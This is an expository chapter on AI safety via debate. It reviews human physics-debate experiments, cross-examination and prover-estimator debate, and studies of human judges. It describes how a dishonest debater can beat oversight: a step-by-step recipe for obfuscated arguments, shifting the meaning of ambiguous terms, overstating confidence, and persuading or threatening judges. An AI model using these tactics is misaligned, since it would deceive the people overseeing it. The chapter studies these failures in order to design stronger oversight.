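The honest expert couldn't keep the debate on the flaw. In one debate about floating ice, the honest expert asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the malicious expert asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the experts ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases.

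Closer reading would not have solved this. Barnes told Filan (2021) to imagine two physicists discussing a problem the listener doesn't understand at all. Each says the other has made a mistake, and even a very attentive listener can't tell which mistake to look into. The physicists know which one to look into, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

The malicious expert could also win by choosing how to frame the problem. A wrong answer often rested on a misleading breakdown of the problem, followed by claims that were each true. Debates seemed to go worse when the malicious expert presented this breakdown well and the honest expert only attacked it than when the honest expert was the one building a case.

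After these failures, the team set a target instead of comparing debate with the baselines. Judges had to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. The experimenters and participants also had to feel that dishonest answers were at a basic disadvantage. The theory behind debate predicts a systematic advantage for honesty, so a small improvement over guessing would not have been enough.

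A high target is also quicker to test. Showing that debate raises accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent would normally take nearly 400 judgments in each condition. But judges who are right only 60 per cent of the time have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least three of the first ten debates wrong, compared with 7 per cent for judges who are right 90 per cent of the time. The team could therefore discard a bad set of rules after a few debates, and it did most of this testing internally.

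### One round at a time

The new rules divided a debate into rounds. In each round, one expert defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it:

1. Both experts write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four claims. The argument can have at most 250 characters, including the claim or objection it supports.
2. Both experts then object to any part of the other's argument. They can object to a single claim or to how the claims fit together, and all of an expert's objections must fit into another 250 characters.
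3. Each expert concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
4. If an expert has challenged any objections, the debate moves to one of them. The next round is only about whether that objection is a good one.
5. The debate ends when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, or when no challenged objections remain. The judge then decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

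Because the experts write at the same time, neither gets the first or last word. Each has to build a case and can attack the other's, so the malicious expert can't force the honest one to only respond.

The rules did not specify who should choose among the challenged objections, so the team took the cautious option and let the malicious expert choose. This makes the test harder, because the malicious expert can object to a sound claim and, if the honest expert challenges the objection, choose it for the next round. The debate may then never reach the flaw in the wrong answer, and the honest expert has to win by defending the sound claim.

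The judge may read earlier rounds for context but should decide only the last one. The judge also knows that exactly one expert is trying to be helpful and truthful. An expert should lose if the judge finds convincing evidence that they lied, since looking for one lie is easier than weighing two whole cases. If both experts agree on a claim, the judge can accept it.

One concern is that both experts might lie during training. Barnes and colleagues replied that debate needs honesty to be the best strategy, so it matters only that an honest expert beats a dishonest one. They were less sure that a model would learn to be honest if judges rewarded complete honesty but didn't reliably favor the expert who lied less. One reader suggested that judges would favor that expert, because the one who lies more often will usually tell the first lie that somebody can expose. But this works only if judges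 punish lies about minor points, and an expert caught in such a lie will argue that it doesn't matter.

It was also unclear what judges should conclude from a concession. If the debate ended because the experts had conceded every objection, the team told judges to assume they would probably have accepted those objections. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this instruction was wrong. A malicious expert with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection more likely than that to succeed, even a weak one. The meaning of a concession therefore depends on the experts' strategies, which depend on how the judge treats concessions.

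### Nine primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight, but the malicious expert says nine.

| Round | Malicious expert's claim | Honest expert's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20. | There are 8. |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10. | There are 4. |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10. | There is only one. |

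The malicious expert claims that there are nine primes up to 20, five of them up to 10. The honest expert objects to the second number, so the malicious expert defends it by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The honest expert then objects to the claim that there are two between 5 and 10. In the last round, the judge only has to check the few numbers in that range, and finds that 7 is the only prime among them, without ever having to count the primes up to 20.

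This works only if everyone agrees on what "between" means. If the range from 5 to 10 includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the malicious expert has counted 5 twice, so the two groups don't add up to five different primes. If the range excludes 5, the groups don't overlap, but the second one contains only one prime, 7.

The honest expert could ask which reading the malicious expert has in mind. But in longer arguments about less familiar ideas, there may be too many such questions to fit into the debate.

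### What counts as the iceberg

The same trick came up in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The malicious expert argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Displacement" means the space an object takes up below the waterline, and "its" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together.

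| What "its displacement" covers | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | Yes | No |
| The ice and the air bubble | No | Yes |

If the honest expert says that the displacement doesn't increase, the malicious expert can claim to have meant only the ice. If the honest expert says that the water won't spill over, the malicious expert can switch back to the whole iceberg. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged.

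The honest expert can point out that the phrase has changed meaning, but this uses much of the character limit and requires the judge to compare two parts of the debate. In practice it didn't work reliably. Judges can't just punish ambiguity either, because honest experts are also ambiguous when they have only 250 characters. Barnes and colleagues list several other things that the displacement "due to" the iceberg could mean, including the air it pushes aside, and whether a statement is correct could depend on which meaning is used. They expected the problem to be much worse with concepts harder than volume.

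Recursing on a single claim made this problem worse, because a judge who sees only one piece of the argument may not notice that the same phrase had a different meaning elsewhere.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes first wanted the experts to write down in advance every claim they might need. This couldn't work because nobody can list everything an opponent might ask about. Barnes told Filan that Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on something similar in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the expert who doesn't know what happened later in the debate.

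In cross-examination, the experimenter saves a copy of an expert at the moment the expert makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long, and the opponent can show the exchange to the judge in place of an argument. This is easy with an AI system, because a developer can save a model and run it again.

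In the iceberg debate, the honest expert asks the copy whether "its displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. There are three possibilities:

- The copy says that it meant only the ice. The honest expert attacks the last step, because more ice below the waterline doesn't mean that more water has to go somewhere else.
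- The copy says that it meant the ice and the air. The honest expert attacks the earlier step, because the air doesn't sink lower in the water but escapes.
- The copy refuses to answer or rejects both options. The honest expert rephrases the question, and if that fails, shows the judge that the other side is being evasive.

A malicious expert could answer at random in the hope that the copy's answer will turn out to be convenient. The rules therefore allow the opponent to ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If the copy picks one of two meanings by tossing a coin each time, the chance that ten answers include both is

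1 − 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 99.8%

The honest expert can then show the judge the contradiction.

Repeated questioning also carries a risk for the honest expert. If a careful person words 5 per cent of answers badly, ten answers will include at least one badly worded answer 40 per cent of the time, and a malicious opponent can show it to the judge. A reader asked about a related case, in which a sound argument uses one term for two different things, and expected the context to make the meaning clear. But that requires judges to read beyond the last round.

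The analogy with complexity theory suggests that cross-examination makes debate considerably more powerful. In the basic version, the experts can settle a dispute about a long calculation, such as counting the primes below an enormous number, by repeatedly cutting it in half. But each cut requires a full description of the calculation's state at the halfway point. If the state is too large to write down, the malicious expert can give a vague description, which may fit both the beginning and the end of the calculation even if no exact state does. The honest expert then doesn't know which half to challenge.

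With cross-examination, the honest expert can ask a copy of the malicious expert from the start of the debate for any single digit of any state. A copy that answers consistently has in effect committed to the whole calculation without writing it out. The honest expert can work out which half of the calculation is wrong and repeat this until one step remains. If the malicious expert now gives different digits for that step, the honest expert can show the judge the copy's earlier answers. This extends the problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but have steps that are easy to check. As in the argument by Irving and colleagues, the experts must have unlimited computing power.

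The proof also requires the honest expert to know how the malicious expert would answer every question. Barnes and colleagues assumed this because both experts would be copies of one model. A reader objected that two copies could still know different things, since each might spend all its time thinking about its own side. The team answered that the experts could share their internal calculations as well as their training, which would make them more like one model consulted twice. It was still uncertain whether anything like this would work in practice.

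Cross-examination could also make training unstable. A malicious expert wants its answers to surprise the opponent, but it also has to match the answers of its own earlier copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they can't agree on one in secret. The researchers thought such a game had no stable solution for training to settle on.

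### People in place of copies

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the experiments needed rules with roughly the same effect. The first method was backtracking. If an expert's answer about an earlier statement surprises the opponent, the debate goes back to the round in which the expert made that statement. The expert commits to the answer, and both sides replay the debate from there. Once they finish a debate without backtracking, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, so the result is the same as if both had committed to their answers in advance.

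Backtracking works only if both experts cooperate. An expert who is about to lose could keep going back forever, and two experts who don't share their plans will constantly surprise each other. The team accepted this because the method only had to stand in for a mechanism that would work with AI systems. But they had to ask the malicious expert to cooperate on procedure while trying to deceive the judge.

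The second method used two teams of two and needed less goodwill. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating while their partners are out of the room. They can write notes for each other about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. In round 5, Alice asks Bob about something he wrote in round 2, and suspects that later events have influenced his answer. She can challenge it as follows:

1. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes up to round 2, and answers the same question.
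2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate so far and sees both answers, without knowing who gave which.
3. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

If Bob has changed his story, the two answers should differ in a predictable way, so Alice's partner should guess correctly more often than not. Otherwise, the partner should do no better than chance.

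The team hadn't tested this method when it published the rules, and readers soon found a serious problem. A coin toss is a good deal for an expert who is losing. Suppose judges would normally choose the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The malicious expert has a 10 per cent chance of winning, but a baseless challenge raises it to 50 per cent, even if a wrong guess means losing immediately. If the debate simply continues after a wrong guess, the chance is 55 per cent:

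0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

A malicious expert who always did this would keep judges' accuracy far below the target, however good the other rules were. One reader called this a fatal flaw and said a baseless challenge should have only a tiny chance of succeeding.

Alice could also use a challenge to get help, because it lets her bring in a partner who has read the whole debate. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a malicious team might use it early to stop the honest team from using it later. Another reader noted that Bob's partner might guess how the debate would develop and give the answer Bob would need.

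A reader proposed restricting challenges to yes-or-no questions and letting Alice win if Bob and his partner gave different answers. Alice's partner would no longer have to guess, but Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people might disagree about it. Bob and his partner could also agree to answer "yes" to everything, although Alice could sometimes word a question so that "yes" helped her.

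By December 2020, the team had a simpler version, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*. A teammate reads the debate only up to the original statement and then answers the opponent's questions. This removes the chance of winning by a lucky guess. It also gives experts a reason to write clear notes about what they mean, since the teammate has little else to go on. However, an honest expert can still suffer if the teammate misreads the notes, which could not happen with an exact copy of the expert.

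### Paying to choose the path

The December rules also changed what experts argued about and judges decided, from whether a claim was true to which of two answers to a question was better. Some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "The king of France is bald" when France has no king. Comparing answers also lets an expert who is unsure say so and beat an overconfident opponent.

In each round, both experts supported their answers with subquestions and answers to them. A new rule added a question to every round about which expert's answer was better, given everything in that round. This dealt with malicious experts who made only true claims but arranged them to suggest something false. If the next round had to be about one of those claims, the honest expert couldn't address the misleading suggestion. The new rule let the honest expert take the debate to the added question and explain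 why the true claims didn't support the conclusion.

The rules still needed a good way to choose the path. If the experts took turns at random, a malicious expert could return to the same unhelpful question whenever it was their turn, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. Barnes told Filan that the team was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because debates that always end in a draw are useless. The solution was to charge for the choice:

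- If neither expert is willing to pay, the debate ends.
- If only one is willing, that expert pays a small part of their score and chooses where the debate goes next.
- If both are willing, the rules select one of them at random.

Suppose a win earns 100 points and each choice deducts 5. An honest expert who knows of a flaw four levels down loses 20 points reaching it and finishes with 80. A malicious expert facing a sound argument can keep making choices, but loses points each time and never finds a flaw that earns them back. The deduction has to suit the depth of the tree, because at 5 points a level, reaching a flaw more than 20 levels down would lose more points than the win earns. The method also assumes that the honest expert knows where the flaw is, and the team later found that this assumption often fails.

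### Scoring answers that are only probable

Experts often have good reason to be unsure, so the rules have to let them give probabilities. But having judges name a winner rewards overconfidence. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest expert correctly says that a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the malicious expert says 99.99 per cent. In the 98 per cent of cases where the claim turns out to be true, the malicious expert looks slightly better. A model trained to win as many debates as possible would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

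They therefore replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, a way of awarding points that gives the best average score to people who state their real beliefs. Their rule measures how strongly the outcome favours one expert's probabilities over the other's. In natural logarithms, the malicious expert gains

ln(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 0.02

when the claim is true, while the honest expert gains

ln(0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 5.3

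when it is false. On average, the honest expert comes out ahead:

0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.09 points per debate

The malicious expert still wins 49 debates out of 50, but loses far more in the remaining one than it gains in all the others. For questions like this one, the win rate would be a misleading measure of whether the rules favour honesty. An experimenter would have to add up scores over many debates, because a short run might not include the rare one in which the expert loses heavily by exaggerating.

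The probabilities of two claims can also depend on each other. Suppose the malicious expert's case needs both A and B to be true. The honest expert knows that exactly one of them is false, but not which one. If the honest expert gives each a probability of 50 per cent, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that the case has a 25 per cent chance of being right. The rules therefore require later answers to take earlier ones as given. The honest expert can then say that A has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that B has no chance of being true if A is, so the chance that both are true is zero.

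### Careful judges who don't know physics

The team had trouble finding suitable judges, who had to know less physics than the experts but still be able to follow an argument. Workers from Positly, another website for recruiting paid participants, gave poor judgments, at least partly because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning.

The team then wrote a short screening test. To pass, candidates had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one physics problem wrong. The physics problems were much easier than the ones in the debates. The first condition excluded careless judges, and the second was meant to exclude people who could solve the debate problems themselves. One wrong answer is a fairly weak sign of ignorance, since someone who knows physics may slip up on an easy problem. The team could also have asked judges for their answers before the debate,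 as originally planned.

Because the team selected judges in this way, the debates provide little evidence about how well an average person would judge them. That may not matter much, since, as one reader pointed out, developers could use debate even if only a small group of people could judge it well. A bigger gap is the team's assumption that judges would follow their instructions. Barnes told Filan about American student debates in which teams argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them, whatever the facts. A persuasive AI system might similarly convince a judge to ignore the rules, or threaten the judge.

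Suitable questions were also hard to find. A good question had to fool attentive judges but not the experts, and it couldn't have a single decisive argument that would end the debate immediately. The team rejected a puzzle about a slinky, a loose coiled spring, because videos clearly showed what happens but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. Other puzzles were so vague that there was a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer, which the team noticed only while writing dishonest arguments for it.

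To keep debates from turning into disputes about wording, the team added a question-definer, who ruled on what the puzzle meant. The experts might ask, for example, whether to ignore friction. The question-definer knew about as much physics as a judge and could read other puzzles from the book to learn what it usually assumed. They saw only questions about the wording, not the debate or the puzzle's answer, so they couldn't easily tell which side a ruling would help.

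### No published win rates

*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (Barnes, August 2020) asked for volunteers to play the malicious expert. They had to be good at physics, be very good at argument and deception, and believe that some dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest experts. The project offered the honest experts $30 an hour and ideally wanted them for at least five hours a week over two months or more. Judges had passed a selection process on Mechanical Turk and had five minutes to decide the final round. Besides physics, the puzzles included some paradoxes from probability and statistics.

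This is a better test than asking colleagues to pretend, because the volunteers wanted to prove the rules wrong. The team planned to start with a few people and fix any problems in the procedure. If no one found a flaw in the debate rules themselves, it would recruit more people or offer prizes for winning dishonestly. Barnes expected the expert with the better answer to win, provided they understood why it was better and had practised.

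OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the results of this test or a win rate for any of its physics debates. The team's two reports don't give the number of debates or how often judges were right, so it is unclear whether any set of rules reached the 90 per cent target. A reader asked in the discussion of the December report whether the team would release the questions and arguments, but nobody replied.

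A convincing result would have required a fair number of debates under the same rules. Even if judges were right every time, it would take 29 debates to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a true accuracy of 90 per cent or lower. The team was changing its rules too often to run that many under one set. Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work and described it as fiddling around with people who pretended to be models. In at least one debate, Barnes played both experts.

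The failures are still informative because the reports explain how free-text debate failed even with good judges and plenty of time. The evidence that the later rules work is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues said that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, and they gave good reasons why it should help with ambiguity, but they didn't measure how much it improved judges' verdicts. By December 2020, the team thought its rule changes had fixed evasion and ambiguity, but it had no fix for long arguments whose flaw neither expert could find.

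## Arguments whose flaw neither expert can find

In the early physics debates, the honest expert usually knew what was wrong with the other side's argument but struggled to show it to the judge. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that clearer communication would not solve. A malicious expert can build a long argument for a wrong answer in which nearly every step is true. Both experts know the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, an expert could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

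In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare the problem to reviewing a program whose author put all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure the program has bugs without being able to point to one, and the author probably doesn't know where they are either.

Irving and others had suggested years earlier that a debate could contain a flawed argument whose flaw neither debater can find, because perfect play can require more computation than the debaters have. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language can often construct such arguments on purpose.

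### A recipe for hiding a mistake

The malicious expert doesn't need to know where the mistake is. The recipe goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim is substantial enough to support your answer and sounds like something an honest expert would say.
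4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat the process for the claims you now have to defend.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Suppose that F is false, and that A, B and C are statements that each have a 50 per cent chance of being true, as far as either expert knows. To defend F, the malicious expert claims "A" and "if A, then F". Splitting each of these once more produces four leaves:

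- Leaf 1: If B, then A.
- Leaf 2: If leaf 1 is true, then A.
- Leaf 3: If C, then "if A, then F".
- Leaf 4: If leaf 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

The first two leaves together prove A, and the last two prove that A implies F. Since F is false, at least one leaf must be false. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which leaves four cases:

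| A | B | C | False leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1 |
| False | False | Either | 2 |
| True | Either | True | 3 |
| True | Either | False | 4 |

This kind of split turns a true claim into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false, so the malicious expert can continue to any depth. Exactly one leaf is always false, and each leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

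After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 leaves, and still only one is false. An honest expert who has to guess at each of ten forks reaches it with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Even an expert who picks the right side 60 per cent of the time reaches the false leaf in only about one debate in 165. To reach it in half of all debates, the expert would have to be right 93 per cent of the time at every fork. The malicious expert only has to write the ten pairs of claims along the path that the debate follows.

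### Why an honest argument can look the same

An honest expert who has reached a true leaf can only say that there must be a mistake elsewhere, but a malicious expert can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The honest expert says the number is not prime, citing a standard quick test and offering a proof that the test is reliable. The malicious expert says it is prime. In a slightly tidied version of their example, the malicious expert claims that the number has no factor below some value X, and none between X and its square root. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so one of these claims is false. But reliably picking the false one, round after round, would amount to factoring the number. The malicious expert can reply that the honest expert's proof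 also contains a mistake that neither of them can find.

Debates over a sound argument and an obfuscated one both end at a claim that one expert calls true and the other calls very probably true. Every such claim in the sound argument is true, but so are 99.9 per cent of them in an obfuscated argument with 1,024 such claims. Checking claims at random would therefore rarely expose the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest expert could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so the opponent should be able to point out any mistake in the proof. In physics, the expert may not be able to convince a judge of this. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano began to write out were also large, with about 30 nodes before they had expanded half of the tree. The experts' probabilities for the final claims differed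 by at most about four percentage points, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest expert.

The researchers considered two possible warning signs of an obfuscated argument, but honest arguments can show both. The first is that the argument is not the reason anyone came to believe the answer. Honest physicists also rely on instincts and shortcuts, and then have to construct a different argument for a layperson. The second is that the argument is long and depends on every step, which is also true of many honest arguments.

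A reader suggested that the honest expert could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the expert's reasons would be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may simply feel that one approach will get messy and another will not.

### Experts who don't know the whole tree

The experimenter can follow just one path through the tree only if an expert can locate the mistake. In an obfuscated argument the expert cannot, because an expert can know the right answer to the root question without knowing the answers to all the subquestions an opponent might invent. The experimenter may then have to check the whole tree.

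The possibility that neither expert can find a flaw also limits what a successful experiment can show. Ought's experts had only a short review to search, so they would soon find any mistake, and even perfect results would be little evidence about long arguments. When judges choose wrongly, the experimenter needs to know whether the honest expert found the flaw but failed to explain it, or never found it. The experimenter can find out by asking the expert to mark the false step privately.

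Amplification has a similar problem, which Barnes described in the discussion of the report. A person may split a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer correctly. For example, the model may wrongly answer no when asked whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X, and the person will combine this with the other answers into a wrong conclusion. Barnes said that a person can't always tell such a tree of subquestions from a good one without expanding all of it.

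The problem also weakens the theoretical case for debate. The proofs about PSPACE and NEXP assume experts with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic experts, debate reaches only MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check quickly using some random choices. They began to look for ways to trust what a model has learned from data, even when it can't justify its answer step by step. They thought theory or experiments in machine learning would suit this better than experiments with people.

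### Writing out every step

One reader of the 2020 report suggested that both experts write out their whole argument before the debate, in language the judge can understand. Each could then look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement in the other's text. Barnes replied that this works only if the argument is short enough to write down, and that it is close to how debate would probably run in practice. In the RSA-2048 example, the rule would stop the malicious expert, who would have to rule out around 10³⁰⁸ possible factors one by one, but not the honest expert, whose proof is short enough to submit.

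*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) formalizes this idea. The experts can produce the full chain of reasoning, but the human judge needs to check only one step. "Doubly efficient" means that the rules save work for both the honest expert and the judge. The honest expert needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. In the paper's example, a model drafts a long legal contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions, but a human rater reads only a few sentences.

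An honest expert who had to check all 1,024 leaves of the ten-level tree, at five minutes each, would need 85 hours. A twenty-level tree has more than a million leaves, and checking them would take about ten years without a break. A model can work much faster, but somebody still has to be able to write the argument. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write a proof that a layperson could verify.

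In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) regard writing everything out as a significant sacrifice. A model that had written a large program would also have to document every piece of it and answer any plausible objection in advance. They instead returned to following a single path and changed the honest opponent's task.

### Betting on which claims are wrong

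In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake, only to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. One expert, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims.
2. The other expert, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability seems wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until the judge can check one directly.

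The prover gains points when the estimator's probability is wrong in the predicted direction and loses them when it is wrong in the other direction. Before the last round, the prover also gains points for predicting how the estimator's probabilities will conflict from one round to the next.

The four-leaf argument shows why obfuscation stops paying. In a simplified game with one round, the estimator knows that one leaf is false but not which, and so gives each a 75 per cent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know either, picks a leaf and says that 75 per cent is too low. If the leaf is true, the prover gains the difference between 1 and 0.75. If it is false, the prover loses 0.75. On average, the prover gains

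0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

If all four leaves are true and a malicious estimator still gives each 75 per cent, an honest prover says this is too low and gains 0.25 every time. Over many debates, the two cases therefore produce different scores, even when the judge can't tell them apart in any single debate.

But if the honest argument has 1,024 leaves, the malicious estimator can give each a probability of 1,023/1,024 and still claim that one of them must be false. The honest prover then gains only 0.001, and detecting such a small advantage would take a very large number of debates.

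The guarantee therefore depends on stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Suppose that 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the prover claims that most studies do. The claim can be false only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong, so a malicious estimator has to give the 60, on average, at least a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. An honest prover can gain 0.25 by challenging these estimates, and would gain as much with 900 studies in the same proportions.

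Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the drug studies, ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a single bad paper can overturn the majority, and ρ is 50. For an argument that needs all of its 1,024 steps, ρ is 1,024.

If the prover can answer every subquestion and has a sufficiently stable argument, honesty is the best strategy on average. If the argument isn't stable enough, the rules tend to reject it, even when it is sound. A malicious expert therefore can't gain from obfuscation, but an honest expert may lose if the only available argument is a long chain of steps.

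In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think that the protocol solved the examples from 2020, or that it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes said the difficulty had always been how to accept long honest arguments, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The objection is fair, but rules that stop debaters from winning by obfuscation are still an improvement.

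Barnes also acknowledged that the honest experts in the physics debates may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For the floating ice cube, they might have added the result of a kitchen experiment to the argument from weight. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence. They don't know whether a judge given three pieces of evidence can tell if the pieces are independent.

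The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the right answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split. The two experts must also have similar knowledge, and Irving acknowledged that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't handle. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three authors who joined later found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

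### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a simpler rule. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the prover loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims support the conclusion. If the claim about the drug is false, a random pick from the 60 supporting studies finds a bad one at least a quarter of the time.

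This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and neither side's best strategy depends on what the other does. It is still expensive. If an argument has five levels and ρ is 4 at each, one debate finds the mistake with a probability of at least

(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

which is the same as guessing at ten forks. With 90 subclaims at each split, the full tree would have nearly six billion leaves, so this is an enormous saving for a model that can repeat the debate thousands of times. A team of human experts cannot do that for a single question.

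Li and colleagues also prove that no debate rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgment as a black box that the experts and the judge can consult but whose structure they can't exploit. When a claim depends on two subclaims that must both be true, ρ is 2, and ten such levels again give 1,024. So no rules of this kind can do much better than guessing on arguments like the extended four-leaf example. Barnes's remaining hope is for rules that can show when experts understand an argument well enough that they would have found any mistake in it. Such rules would have to use more information than these proofs allow.

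### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how often obfuscated arguments arise or whether people can recognise them. When a reader asked in 2020 whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, Barnes said the team had not tested this systematically. By 2025, Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe would fail for many claims. Irving said experiments since the original work had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem.

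Short debates also leave little room for arguments whose flaw neither expert can find. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters argue for three rounds under a word limit. They can mislead a judge in many ways within those limits, but they can't build an argument that branches into a thousand claims.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages, but the training did not work. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent even though it had the passage. Guan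 and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training. But models that can't split a claim coherently are a poor test of that explanation, and the experiment did not measure obfuscation.

Other recent results are only indirectly relevant. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, models debated code and logic, and most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. This is what one would expect if critics can point to an error immediately, which they can't do with an obfuscated argument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Judges with this tendency would probably be hard to persuade that a plausible argument contains a mistake nobody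 can point to.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes running prover-estimator debate with human participants and measuring how small changes affect the outcome. The researcher Jacob Pfau has suggested a way to study how often stable arguments exist. Two experts would read a textbook proof that the judge can't see, then debate whether it uses a particular theorem. A malicious expert could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest expert would have to argue from what mathematicians find natural or clear. Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

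## Choosing tasks and controls: experiments with human judges

OpenAI published no win rates for its physics debates, but later researchers measured how often human judges reach the right answer. In at least four studies since 2023, judges were right more often after a debate than after consultancy, by nine or ten percentage points each time. In consultancy, the judge hears only one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The importance of this gap depends on the questions the researchers chose and on whether consultancy is a fair comparison.

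### What a usable task needs

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list criteria for choosing a task. These six do most of the work:

- The experimenter knows the right answer. Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, but on such a question nobody can score the judge.
- A wrong answer is plausible. Otherwise the honest expert wins however poor the judge is.
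- The experts know more than the judge. Otherwise it is simpler to ask the judge directly.
- The full argument is too long to write out. If one expert can prove the answer in a single statement, there is nothing left to debate.
- The judge can check some facts. Irving and Askell's counterexample is a coin toss that only the two debaters have seen.
- Nothing gives the liar away. A person may hesitate, look shifty or need extra time to invent a story, and an AI system might do none of these things.

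Researchers also want enough questions and participants for useful statistics and, ideally, realistic tasks that involve known human biases. Few tasks meet all these requirements, partly because someone has to know the correct answer while a wrong one still has to sound plausible.

Experiments lose an important measure when their questions have no known answers. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, so it could study how persuasive the debaters were but not how often judges were right.

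### One pixel, or one sentence from Wikipedia

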